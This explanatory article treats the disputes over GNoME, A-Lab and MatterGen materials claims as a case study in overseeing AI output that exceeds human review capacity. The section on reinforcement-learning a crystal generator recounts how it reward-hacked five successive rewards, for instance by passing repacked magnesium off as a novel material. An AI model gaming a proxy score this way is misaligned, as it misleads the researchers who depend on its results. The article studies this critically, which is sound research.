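# What the AI materials-discovery disputes teach about overseeing superhuman AI output

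## The disputed claims and the problem of checking a more capable system

Between 2023 and 2025, three research groups announced that AI systems had discovered, made or designed new crystalline materials, in one case hundreds of thousands of them. The systems were Google DeepMind's GNoME, Microsoft's MatterGen, and A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Outside chemists disputed much of what the groups claimed, and the argument continued into 2026.

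The dispute is about solid-state chemistry, but it bears on what AI safety researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check the work of a system that knows things they do not or produces more than they can read. Researchers mostly study this problem in small, planned experiments, whereas here a similar situation arose in public without anyone planning it.

### Predicting a crystal and making one

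A crystal is a solid whose atoms sit in a pattern that repeats in all three dimensions. In table salt, sodium and chlorine alternate on a cubic grid. Inorganic crystals include salts, oxides, minerals, metals and alloys, but not most of the carbon compounds that organic chemists study. A full description of a crystal gives the size and shape of its smallest repeating block, called the unit cell, along with the elements in it and the position of each atom.

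Predicting a crystal means writing down such a description for a compound that nobody has made, then calculating whether it would hold together. The usual calculation is density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical approximation that gives the energy of a proposed arrangement of atoms, normally at absolute zero. Chemists compare this energy with that of the alternatives, because a crystal tends to turn into another crystal, or a mixture of several, if its atoms would have a lower energy that way. The most stable known options form a boundary called the convex hull. A crystal on the hull counts as stable. Any other crystal has an "energy above the hull", the amount by which its energy exceeds that of the most stable known alternative with the same composition. Diamond lasts even though it lies slightly above the hull, since carbon has a lower energy as graphite.

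Making a crystal is slower. A chemist typically mixes powders of simpler compounds and heats them for hours. The resulting powder may contain several different crystals. Berkeley Lab (2023) said a person needs months to create one new material, if the attempt succeeds at all.

Then the chemist has to find out what is in the powder. The standard tool is powder X-ray diffraction (PXRD). X-rays scatter off the regular layers of atoms at particular angles, and a detector records peaks whose positions and heights are characteristic of the crystals present. To analyze the pattern, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They start from a model of one crystal structure, or of several mixed together, calculate the pattern it would give, and adjust the model until the calculated pattern matches the whole measured one as closely as possible. A close fit does not prove what the powder is, because many different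 structures can give the same pattern, as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out. A careful chemist therefore also checks whether a known compound would fit as well.

### Two catalogues

To check whether a crystal is already known, researchers look it up in databases, two of which matter most. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) mainly records crystals that people have made or found in nature and then measured. Its publisher, the German research-information institute FIZ Karlsruhe, describes it in *About ICSD* as an almost exhaustive list of inorganic structures published since 1913. It held 335,032 structures in April 2026, according to the publisher's *ICSD News*. Since 2017 the editors have also accepted calculated structures from peer-reviewed journals. Users can search these structures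 separately, and they made up about 11% of the second release of 2025.

Berkeley Lab founded the Materials Project in 2011 as a free database of calculated properties of materials. It covers compounds from the ICSD and predicted compounds that nobody has reported making. An entry is marked "theoretical" if it has no counterpart in the ICSD.

The "theoretical" mark is an unreliable test of whether a compound is new, because compounds that chemists already know can carry it. Leeman and colleagues note that many known compounds are missing from the ICSD, especially those with compositional disorder, in which two or more elements randomly share the same kind of site in a crystal. Sodium and potassium do this in mixed crystals of their chlorides. The Materials Project contains no disordered crystals; every element in it has its own site.

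### What the three groups reported

DeepMind published GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) in *Nature* on 29 November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that ran in rounds. Programs generated candidate crystals in two ways. They swapped elements in known structures, which gave more than a billion candidates, or tried random arrangements of atoms for a promising formula. A neural network then estimated each candidate's energy. The network treats a crystal as a graph, with atoms as points and lines joining close neighbours, and needs far less computation than DFT. The researchers ran full DFT calculations on the promising candidates and added the results to the network's training data for the next round.

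After six rounds, DFT calculations supported more than 80% of the network's selections in the element-swapping branch, up from less than 6% at the start. This is a large gain in efficiency, though both the selections and the check on them were computed.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the earlier databases. Many of these competed with one another, and 381,000 remained on the hull after the team redrew it to include the new structures. By the team's count, the number of known computationally stable crystals rose from 48,000 to 421,000. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), called the 2.2 million crystals "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge".

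The experimental support for GNoME's predictions was a set of 736 predicted structures that Merchant and colleagues also found among the experimental ones in the ICSD. Other laboratories had made these crystals independently after 2021, when the database snapshots that GNoME started from were taken. The matches amount to roughly one for every 520 structures on the stable list. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others.

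The A-Lab paper appeared in *Nature* on the same day. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the laboratory had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days of continuous work. They knew of no earlier synthesis reports for 52 of the 58 targets. Two more targets formed when people reground and reheated the samples by hand, so critics often discuss 43 compounds.

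A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, not GNoME, though the two are easy to confuse because news of the two papers arrived together. DeepMind's data served as a second check on the targets' stability. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 successes from 57 targets and describes how the team selected them. The team took "theoretical" entries on the hull or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of it, and dropped compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements. They also removed any composition found in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 looked stable in air, and from those the team chose targets whose ingredients they could readily get.

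For each target, software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with known compounds. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and ran an eight-minute X-ray scan. A neural network identified the crystals from the resulting pattern. A second program then carried out the Rietveld refinement. The team had trained it by reinforcement learning to reduce the difference between the calculated and measured patterns. A run counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. Otherwise, a planning algorithm used the failed result to suggest another recipe. In the original count, 37% of 355 recipes produced their target. People analysed patterns by hand when the automatic fit was poor, but otherwise the same system both made the powder and identified it.

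MatterGen came a little over a year later, in January 2025. It instead starts from a property the user wants and generates crystals to match. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) built it as a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators. They scrambled 607,683 computed structures step by step, altering the elements, the positions and the shape of the unit cell, and trained a network to undo the scrambling. The trained network can then turn a random arrangement into something like a plausible crystal.

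Their definition of "stable" was looser than the other two groups', allowing energies up to 0.1 electronvolts per atom above the hull, ten times A-Lab's margin. Against their largest reference set, 75% of the generated structures met that definition and 3% lay below the hull. Their test for "new" was stricter in one respect, because it compared each structure with 117,652 disordered crystals from the ICSD as well as 850,384 ordered ones.

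The laboratory evidence for MatterGen was a single proof of concept. The team asked for crystals with four values of bulk modulus, a measure of how hard a solid is to compress, and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Filters cut these 32,768 to 75, experts picked four to try, and one attempt succeeded. The product was an oxide of tantalum and chromium, TaCr₂O₆, in a disordered version of the predicted structure. The target was 200 gigapascals and the team's best estimate from measurement was 169, which supports their statement that they came within 20%. But 169 was the highest of four measurements, and the team chose it because the powder sample was probably not fully compact. The average, 158, misses the target by 21%. Microsoft's own account of the work, *MatterGen*, called the compound a novel material.

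Specialists soon objected. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. Cheetham and Seshadri found little in GNoME's lists that was novel, credible and useful in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). Gerbrand Ceder, who leads A-Lab, defended its results with further data (Chemistry World, 2024).

### Why oversight is hard to test

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors, human or machine, reliably judge the work of a more capable AI system. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Ordinary supervision assumes a supervisor who can tell good work from bad. Without one, it is hard even to know whether another method of supervision works, because,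 as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes, the tasks are by definition ones that people struggle to evaluate.

A useful test of an oversight method needs a task on which the system outperforms most reviewers but someone can still grade the answers. If nobody can grade them, researchers can't tell whether the supervisors' verdicts are right, and if the supervisors could have judged the task unaided, the test doesn't show whether the method helps. Bowman and colleagues recommend experiments that meet both conditions, known as sandwiching, in which experts take no part until the end, when they grade what the non-experts did.

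Such tasks are hard to find. In their own multiple-choice trial, Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each of two tasks because that person had beaten the model without its help. The set of suitable tasks also changes as systems improve, because fewer people can do the grading.

The volume of output is a separate difficulty, because a reviewer who could judge any one output may still be unable to check a million. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on extending human review to large volumes of AI output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the common proposals, such as giving the weaker overseer more computing power or having strong systems debate one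 another, might not scale to superhuman systems.

### An experiment nobody designed

A natural experiment is an event that nobody arranged for research but that creates the conditions a researcher would have wanted. For example, if one of two neighbouring towns lowers its speed limit, a researcher can compare accidents in both. The drawback is that the researcher doesn't control the conditions. The towns may differ in other ways, and the researcher has to rely on whatever records people kept.

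The materials disputes largely fit this description. GNoME produced far more structures than anyone could read. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 384,870 entries in the public list of stable structures, and a chemist who checked ten a day, every day, would need about 105 years. Most people who heard the claims had no means of judging them. A few specialists did, and they could check samples of the work because DeepMind had released its predicted structures and the A-Lab team had released its diffraction data.

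The disputes differ in some ways from the problem of checking a more capable system. The AI systems exceeded chemists in speed and volume much more than in judgement. Ceder wrote in December 2023 that a human could do a better refinement on A-Lab's samples, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. There was no comparison group, and the critics chose what to examine. A planned experiment would treat the experts' grades as the correct answers, but here the criticised researchers could contest the critics' findings, sometimes with good reason. The record also leaves out any errors that every critic missed.

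Still, outsiders did notice problems, and their objections led to a correction of the A-Lab paper. How far that should reassure anyone about more capable systems depends on what made it possible. Four conditions look important:

- Errors that repeat. If many wrong outputs share one cause, a reviewer who finds the cause can recognise the others without starting afresh each time. Repetition is no help while the cause stays hidden. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes that danger for AI-run safety research, where results could look compelling and contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents spot.
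- Reviewers with the right knowledge. Someone may be expert in neural networks, or in DFT, and have no idea which elements tend to share a site in a real crystal.
- A producer not optimised to convince. Developers train an AI system towards some measurable goal. Where that goal includes the approval of reviewers, training can favour whatever reviewers find persuasive, whether or not it is true.
- An arbiter, meaning a test outside the reviewers' opinions that can settle whether a claim is true. In chemistry this is usually an experiment: another laboratory can make the powder again, or examine it with a different instrument. In mathematics it can be a program that checks proofs.

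## How computed stability came to stand in for a useful new material

Many of the objections to GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen stem from a choice all three groups made before any of the systems ran, which was to rely on estimated energy above the hull to separate promising crystals from the rest. Someone looking for a new material wants a compound that nobody has made, that a laboratory could make, and that would be useful. No program can check all that for a million candidates, but a program can estimate each one's energy above the hull. AI researchers use the term proxy objective for a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want.

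### The convex hull in numbers

Suppose two made-up elements, A and B, form only one known compound, AB, and someone proposes a new one, A₃B. Chemists give a compound's energy relative to that of its separate elements, so pure A and pure B are both at zero. AB has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom.

Four atoms of A₃B could separate into two atoms of A and one pair AB. The two A atoms contribute nothing and the pair contributes 2 × (−0.40) = −0.80 eV, which comes to −0.20 eV per atom. If DFT gives A₃B an energy of −0.15, it lies 0.05 eV per atom above the hull. If DFT gives −0.25, it lies 0.05 below the old hull, and the hull has to be redrawn to pass through it. In general:

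energy above the hull = E − min(f₁E₁ + f₂E₂ + …)

Here E is the candidate's energy per atom, E₁, E₂ and so on are the energies of the known competitors, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the shares of the atoms that go into each. The minimum is over all mixtures of competitors that have the same overall composition as the candidate.

A compound can be strongly bonded and still be unstable. At −0.15 eV, A₃B is lower in energy than the separate elements but higher than a mixture of A and AB. The result also depends on which competing compounds people have thought to include. Suppose another group later computes A₂B at −0.36 eV. A mixture of A₂B and A now reaches −0.27 eV at the composition of A₃B, so the candidate at −0.25 eV, which had looked like a discovery, is now 0.02 eV above the hull, even though its own energy hasn't changed.

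There were good reasons for relying on this number. Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues (2026) say in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* that a DFT estimate takes hours per material and an experiment takes days. Machine-learned substitutes for DFT cut the hours to minutes. They also cite an earlier survey of the ICSD, in which about half of the compounds lay on the hull and 90% of the others lay within 0.067 eV per atom of it. Compounds that people have made therefore nearly always have a low energy above the hull. But the survey couldn't test whether people can make nearly every compound with a low energy, because the ICSD is a database of finished crystals and contains no failed attempts.

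### Why the calculation favours order

DFT energies hold at absolute zero, but chemists make most inorganic crystals in furnaces, where the arrangement with the lowest energy doesn't always win. At a given temperature and pressure a solid tends towards the lowest free energy:

G = H − TS

H is the enthalpy, which for a solid at ordinary pressure is almost the same as its energy. T is the temperature, and S is the entropy, which grows with the number of ways the atoms can be arranged. At absolute zero the last term is zero. As the temperature rises, it increasingly favours crystals whose atoms can be arranged in many ways.

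The atoms in an ordered crystal have effectively only one arrangement, because each element occupies its own sites. In a disordered crystal, different elements can occupy the same kind of site, so the number of possible arrangements is vast. Ten magnesium atoms and ten nickel atoms can fill twenty sites in 184,756 ways, and even a speck of powder contains many trillions of atoms.

As Peng and Zhong (2026) explain in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, DFT misses this because the calculation needs one definite element at each site, while a crystallographer can record a site as half magnesium and half nickel. Small unit cells make the problem worse. If a cell has room for one magnesium atom and one nickel atom, repeating it puts the same arrangement everywhere, so the computed crystal is perfectly ordered. Researchers can instead calculate many larger cells with different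 arrangements, which takes a lot of computation, or replace the two elements with a fictitious average atom, which loses the local detail. Cheetham and Seshadri accept that suitable tools exist but consider them too demanding for a search on GNoME's scale.

Specialists knew about this limit well before GNoME. *Automated computation of materials properties*, a 2018 review, describes the hull as a way to predict the stability of ordered compounds at zero temperature and notes that entropy matters more as the temperature rises.

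One of A-Lab's targets, MgTi₂NiO₆, shows how large the missing term can be. The predicted structure puts magnesium and nickel on separate sites, but Leeman and colleagues point out that the two metals share sites in the known compound of the same composition. This difference affects two of the ten atomic sites in each formula unit.

For ideal mixing, the entropy per site is −k Σ x ln x, where x is each element's share of the sites and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. With equal shares this comes to k ln 2. At 1,300 K, close to the 1,000 °C that A-Lab used for another of its oxides, the term TS is:

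1,300 × 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.693 ≈ 0.078 eV per mixed site

Two such sites among ten atoms give 2 × 0.078 / 10, or about 0.016 eV per atom. If DFT finds that the ordered arrangement is lower in energy by less than this, the disordered one is more stable at 1,300 K. An advantage of 0.005 eV per atom would be gone above roughly 420 K, while an advantage of 0.03 eV per atom would keep the ordered arrangement more stable even at 1,300 K.

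The missing 0.016 eV per atom is larger than the 0.01 eV per atom margin that A-Lab allowed when it chose its targets. Cooling the sample doesn't necessarily restore the order, because atoms in a cool solid move too slowly to rearrange.

The formula for ideal mixing assumes that every arrangement has the same energy. In real crystals some neighbours fit together better than others, so the atoms never mix completely at random and k ln 2 is an upper limit on the entropy. The same preferences also lower the energy of the disordered crystal. This effect can outweigh the loss of entropy, in which case ideal mixing overestimates the temperature at which order disappears. *Computing binary alloy phase diagrams with explicit configurational and vibrational entropy* (2026) gives an example for an alloy of equal parts gold and copper. The computed temperature was about 857 K with ideal mixing and 731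 K when the researchers sampled realistic arrangements.

Some mixtures do stay ordered in a hot furnace. For an oxide of titanium and zirconium, *Short-range order and local distortions in entropy stabilized oxides* (2024) reports a computed ordering transition of 1,290 K and a measured one between 1,333 and 1,433 K. With four metals on the shared sites instead of two, the ideal entropy doubles and the computed transition drops to 670 K.

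*AFLOW for alloys* (2023) reports that, across combinations of 45 metals, adding another element gave an energy advantage, and so an ordered compound, in 59% of the two-metal systems, 16% of the three-metal systems and 0.3% of the four-metal systems. This decline matters for catalogues that contain many complicated formulas. One GNoME entry that Cheetham and Seshadri single out, Dy₆Y₂Ho₁₁Lu(Cd₃Ru)₂, combines six metals. Four of them are rare earths, which are so alike that they readily take one another's places, but a calculation at absolute zero will still produce an ordered arrangement of them.

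A search that ignores entropy can also reject crystals that people could make, because a disordered compound may be unstable at absolute zero but stable in the furnace. Critics have focused far more on the false discoveries. Leeman and colleagues estimated that this error alone made two thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes false discoveries.

### Credible, novel and useful

A compound with a low computed energy can fail to be a new material for reasons other than disorder. Cheetham and Seshadri propose three tests for a prediction. It should be credible, meaning that someone could make the proposed structure and composition. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of a known compound. And there should be some evidence that it is useful, because chemists usually call a compound a material only once it has shown some use.

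The energy above the hull provides only partial evidence on the first test. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, contains whole fluorine molecules, some isolated and others linking the metal atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri know of no fluoride with either feature and think such a crystal is highly improbable at normal pressure. They suspect that entries with a large excess of elements like fluorine appear because it is difficult to compare a solid with a gas in these calculations. If so, this error is separate from disorder, and correcting for entropy wouldn't remove it.

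A compound counted as new if it had no match in a database. K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ had none, but chemists have long known K₃Nd(PO₄)₂, and arsenates often have the same structure as the corresponding phosphates. The predicted unit cell is almost identical to the phosphate's. An experienced chemist could have written down the formula without a neural network, though perhaps nobody had made the compound.

The stability calculation didn't measure usefulness. Cheetham and Seshadri found that 18,138 entries in GNoME's list of stable structures, or 4.7%, contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium-227, and actinium compounds have no industrial use. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. The computed energies of these crystals may well be right, since DFT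 models how atoms bond and has no term for radioactivity or scarcity. A filter can easily remove such entries, and A-Lab's team used one when choosing targets.

DeepMind suggested a use for only a few entries, as possible solid electrolytes for lithium batteries, which must let lithium ions move easily. Cheetham and Seshadri found these encouraging but doubted that they would work. The compounds contain elements such as tellurium and iodine, which let lithium through but tend to break down at a battery's voltages. Oxygen and fluorine withstand the voltage but usually hold the lithium too tightly. A search that optimises for one of these properties can easily select materials that lack the other.

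### A score for generated crystals

Programs like MatterGen that generate crystals from scratch needed some measure of progress, and the field settled on the share of their output that is stable, unique and novel, or SUN. Betala, Gleason and colleagues (2025), in *LeMat-GenBench*, turned it into a standard benchmark. A developer submits around 2,500 generated crystals. Software discards malformed ones, for instance those with atoms almost on top of each other, and applies three tests to the rest:

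- A crystal is stable if it lies on or below the hull, and metastable if it lies up to 0.1 eV per atom above it. Many researchers accept both and report the looser score, mSUN. Three machine-learned energy models estimate the energies, against a reference set of about five million structures.
- It is unique if it doesn't repeat another crystal in the same batch.
- It is novel if it matches nothing in the reference database.

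Each test has known faults. Betala and colleagues acknowledge that the cutoff of 0.1 eV from the hull is a rule of thumb. A structure can meet it and still be so unstable that the slightest disturbance turns it into something else. The cutoff also puts a crystal at 0.101 eV in the same class as one at 2 eV.

For the other two tests, programs usually compare crystals with a matching tool that returns only yes or no. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, show that this answer leaves out how similar two crystals are. Zinc oxide and gallium nitride can have the same structure, while bismuth telluride has a very different one. The usual tool treats zinc oxide as equally different from gallium nitride and bismuth telluride, because it counts any change of element as a complete mismatch. A known phosphate with its phosphorus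 replaced by arsenic therefore passes as novel. Betala and colleagues add that most studies don't handle disorder in these comparisons, so an ordered version of a known disordered crystal can also pass.

A high score doesn't show that machine learning contributed much, either. Nathan Szymanski and Christopher Bartel, who both worked on A-Lab, compared four generative models with two simple baselines that don't use machine learning to generate crystals. One enumerated structures at random, and the other swapped ions in known crystals. The baselines matched the generative models on the score, according to *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues, 2026).

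Bartel and Szymanski also worked with Schlesinger on a study of the next step, making the crystal. The team examined 2,673 oxides from a generative model and found that 40% lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. They then checked whether any pair of starting powders would favour the target over by-products. Compounds that look equally stable can differ sharply on this second test. LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃ lie 0.031 and 0.033 eV per atom above the hull, but the ingredients of LaNb₃O₉ release far more energy by forming LaNbO₄ instead. Only 16% of the generated oxides passed both tests.

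The 16% is an estimate. The team made none of the 2,673 oxides, and they set the second limit from 2,495 published reactions, 92% of which met it. They considered only recipes with two solid ingredients and left out the entropy of disorder. Still, they found that three of the four machine-learned predictors of whether a compound can be made passed a larger share of the oxides, between 50% and 77%. The same three passed 39% to 66% of the oxides more than 0.2 eV per atom above the hull, even though making any compound that far above it would be exceptional.

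### Training a generator to raise the score

So far the score has only been a way to judge crystals after a program has produced them. Prakash and colleagues made the score, or something close to it, the target of training, and their experiment shows most clearly what can then go wrong.

They started with the generator OMatG, which turns random noise into a crystal by choosing an element for each atom and moving the atoms into place. It was trained on MP-20, which *Generative models for crystalline materials* (Metni, Ruple and colleagues, 2025) describes as a collection of about 45,000 Materials Project crystals with small unit cells. Because OMatG assigns each atom a single element, it produces only ordered crystals.

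The team then applied reinforcement learning, in which a formula called the reward scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In each of 750 rounds, the generator produced four groups of 16 crystals. A program moved each crystal's atoms to nearby low-energy positions and calculated the reward. Training then favoured the crystals that scored above their group's average. A run took about eight hours on one graphics processor.

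In the final version, the share of metastable, unique and novel crystals rose from 13.4% to 45.5%. Generating 47,795 crystals with the original model and keeping the 2,500 with the best stability reward gave only 7.7%, because most of those were already known. Training that could adjust the atoms' positions but not the choice of elements gave 9.8%. The gain seems to have come mainly from learning which elements to combine.

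The researchers describe repairing five rewards, each after the generator had learned to exploit it. AI researchers call such exploitation reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy objective without achieving what the objective was meant to measure.

1. An early reward measured how little the atoms moved when they settled. Training produced crystals that barely moved but had implausible energies.
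2. Formation energy, the energy relative to the separate elements, came next. Fluorides bond strongly, and the share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. The median crystal lay 1.08 eV per atom above the hull, because even more stable competitors existed.
3. The team switched to energy relative to the hull, with more credit the further a crystal fell below it. The generator drifted towards combinations of lithium and oxygen that the energy model wrongly placed far below the hull, in a region with few known competitors.
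4. They stopped giving extra credit below the hull but kept a term for the crystal's geometry. The fluorine share climbed again, from 11% to 59%, and the typical crystal now had only three known competitors near the hull. A penalty for straying from the original model failed to stop the drift.
5. They withheld credit from any crystal with fewer than 12 such competitors. This cost the generator nothing, since those crystals simply dropped out of the comparison, and it began to fill that region with single elements.

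The fifth case is the most instructive because the benchmark accepted the results. Magnesium normally has a hexagonal structure. The generator produced magnesium with its atoms packed in a cubic pattern. This structure has nearly the same energy and matched nothing in the database, so the software counted it as a metastable, unique and novel material. When the team ran 20 of these repackings through MatterGen's published evaluation code, 16 passed as stable, unique and novel.

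| Version of the generator | Successes out of 2,500 | Single elements among them | Compounds among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 (13.4%) | 7 | 329 |
| Trained without a penalty for single elements | 939 (37.6%) | 502 | 437 |
| Trained with the penalty | 1,138 (45.5%) | 4 | 1,134 |

Single elements made up 53.5% of the successes in the run without the penalty. The headline score nearly tripled, but the number of compounds rose by only a third, which the score alone would not have revealed. With the penalty, the number of compounds more than tripled.

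That final result held up fairly well. DFT, which was not part of the reward, agreed with the machine-learned energies about metastability for 20 of the 22 crystals checked from the final model where the hull had enough competitors. The reward and the benchmark both counted novelty and uniqueness, but a version without those terms still reached 39.3%.

However, the improvement is narrower than it first looks. The number of new crystals on or below the hull fell from 8 to 7, so practically all the gain was in crystals up to 0.1 eV per atom above it. Of the successes, 23.5% were in regions where the hull had few competing compounds. DFT can confirm a crystal's energy there but not its stability, because the DFT hull is missing the same compounds. The share of output that failed the basic validity checks also rose, from 6% to 30% in the final model.

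Of the 22 crystals from the final model in the list of DFT checks, 12 combine two or more rare earths, in formulas such as Nd₈TmY and HoNdPrTb₅. The team chose the sample to cover different numbers of elements, so 12 in 22 isn't an estimate for the whole output. But chemists expect these metals to share sites at random, and a check at absolute zero can't detect that disorder. The guards closed the exploits that the researchers had noticed, but none of them dealt with disorder.

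### A fixed gap and a widening one

GNoME's proxy also differed from its goal, but nobody trained GNoME to exploit the difference. DFT at absolute zero favours ordered crystals, and it does so just as much when a chemist draws a single crystal by hand. GNoME's network learned to predict DFT energies accurately and was not rewarded for making crystals look stable. Choosing the lowest estimated energies from a very large pool did create some pressure, because it selects a disproportionate number of crystals whose energy is estimated too low. But this selection doesn't teach the generator to produce more such crystals.

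In the unguarded run, reinforcement learning raised the share of the generator's successes that were single elements from 2% to more than half. A second generator, which had learned from a database about twenty times larger, produced no single-element successes in 1,000 crystals before reinforcement learning and 104 in 1,000 after it.

A reviewer can learn something about the rest of GNoME's catalogue from a fair sample, because the catalogue doesn't change. But sampling the second generator before training would have revealed no sign of the fault. Error rates measured before optimisation don't apply to the output produced after it, and the same may be true when the reward is a person's approval.

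### Predictions as signposts

The predictions can still help chemists decide where to look, and the critics themselves make much of this case. Cheetham and Seshadri write that GNoME produces credible overall compositions, which gives them confidence in the underlying approach. They were impressed that it found a new composition, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈, in a well-known family of alloys that tolerates a lot of disorder. Leeman and colleagues accept that Mg₃NiO₄, an ordered compound A-Lab failed to make, might still form by another route.

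A prediction can be a useful guide even when the predicted structure is wrong in detail. MatterGen's one laboratory success was disordered, but it had the right elements in the right proportions, and its stiffness was close to what the team had asked for. Prakash and colleagues are similarly modest about their crystals that have few known competitors. They call these crystals candidates and suggest computing the missing competitors of a promising one before drawing any conclusion.

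The strength of this defence depends on how much work a wrong prediction wastes. Another DFT calculation takes hours, so a list with many errors can still be useful if further computation will remove them. A chemist who spends months on a synthesis needs a much more accurate list, and one that includes thousands of promethium and actinium compounds has not had even the simplest filtering. The defence also supports a smaller claim than the "order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity" that DeepMind's researchers announced in *Nature*. Cheetham and Seshadri's description, a list of proposed compounds, fits the evidence better.

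## How experts recognised the errors: one cause repeated many times

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, began posting objections to the A-Lab paper on X within days of its publication. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he also wrote to *Nature* that some fitted diffraction patterns differed enough from the measured ones to cast doubt on the paper's central claim. Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, then suggested that they do a fuller analysis together. Chemistry World (2024) reported that they found "systematic errors all the way through".

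Many of A-Lab's supposedly different products had the same diffraction pattern, which was one clue that the errors shared a cause. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that A-Lab had made several variants of the same compound by substituting elements, and had counted each as new because its formula was different.

### Testing known compounds first

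Leeman, Palgrave, Schoop and their co-authors recovered the measurements from plots in the A-Lab paper's supplement. Their tracing software had trouble with the green dots that marked the measurements, so they traced the calculated pattern and the curve showing its difference from the measured one, then added the two together. They then ran their own Rietveld refinements in the program that A-Lab had used. They admitted that the recovered data were worse than the originals, and they didn't know the instrument's settings. These limits matter little when a strong peak is missing from a fit, but more when the argument depends on small differences in peak height.

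The experts first tried to explain the pattern with known compounds. A chemist who heats elements X, Y and Z together to make XYZ may instead get XY, YZ, a different compound of all three, or unreacted ingredients. If these products explain the pattern, there is no reason to conclude that the powder contains anything new. Leeman and colleagues objected that the A-Lab analysis had looked for signs of the target without properly testing these alternatives.

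A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, for example, left several clear peaks unexplained. The critics accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known substances: the starting materials tin oxide and zirconium oxide, a barium tin oxide, and a barium oxide in which tin and zirconium share sites. A model with four components can match a pattern more easily than a model with one, so it should fit somewhat better anyway. But all four substances could plausibly be present in a powder that hadn't finished reacting.

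By A-Lab's own figures, the target made up less than half of the product for seven of the 43 compounds. Leeman and colleagues sorted the errors in the other 36. (A-Lab's later correction also counts 36 successes, but they are not the same 36.)

| Error | Claims affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Very poor fit to the measured pattern | 18 |
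| Fit used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Of the 36 claims, 35 had at least one error, and some had several. The exception was CaFe₂P₂O₉. A-Lab seems to have made it as predicted, but another group had recently reported it, so the critics didn't count it as new either.

The A-Lab paper had disclosed that when the team suspected disorder was behind a poor fit, they switched to a disordered version of the target structure. Leeman and colleagues replied that this changed the prediction to suit the data, and that in most of these cases the ICSD already contained the disordered version.

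Of the 24 claims without evidence of ordering, 13 had no other error in the critics' table. A reviewer who checked only how well the calculated patterns matched the measured ones would probably have accepted those 13. To object to them, someone had to know that a disordered alternative was likely and ask whether the data ruled it out.

### The missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄

Mg₃NiO₄ is the clearest example. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of table salt, and the two metals can replace each other in any proportion. The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal, with nickel at the corners of a cube and magnesium at the centres of its faces. In the known mixed oxides, magnesium and nickel are scattered at random over these sites.

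The two arrangements give different diffraction patterns. In both, the atoms lie in flat layers half a cube's width apart. In the disordered crystal, every layer has the same average composition, so the X-rays scattered by neighbouring layers cancel out exactly at one angle, near 21.1°. In the ordered crystal, layers whose metal sites are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers whose metal sites are all magnesium. Nickel scatters X-rays more strongly because its atoms have 28 electrons and magnesium's have 12, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak should appear at that angle.

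A-Lab's pattern has no such peak. The structure file the A-Lab team supplied for this compound also has magnesium and nickel sharing sites at random.

The size of the unit cell shows what the product probably was. In a solid solution, where one element randomly replaces another, the length of the cell's edge changes roughly in proportion to the composition. Chemists call this Vegard's law. The edge is 4.214 ångströms long in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). A-Lab's file gives 4.20311, so the nickel share of the metal atoms is about:

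(4.214 − 4.20311) / (4.214 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

Nickel should make up 0.25 of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄. The cell size indicates that the metals formed a single crystal in the intended proportions, but not how they are arranged. The missing peak is evidence against the predicted arrangement. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made one of a series of mixed oxides that chemists had studied for years.

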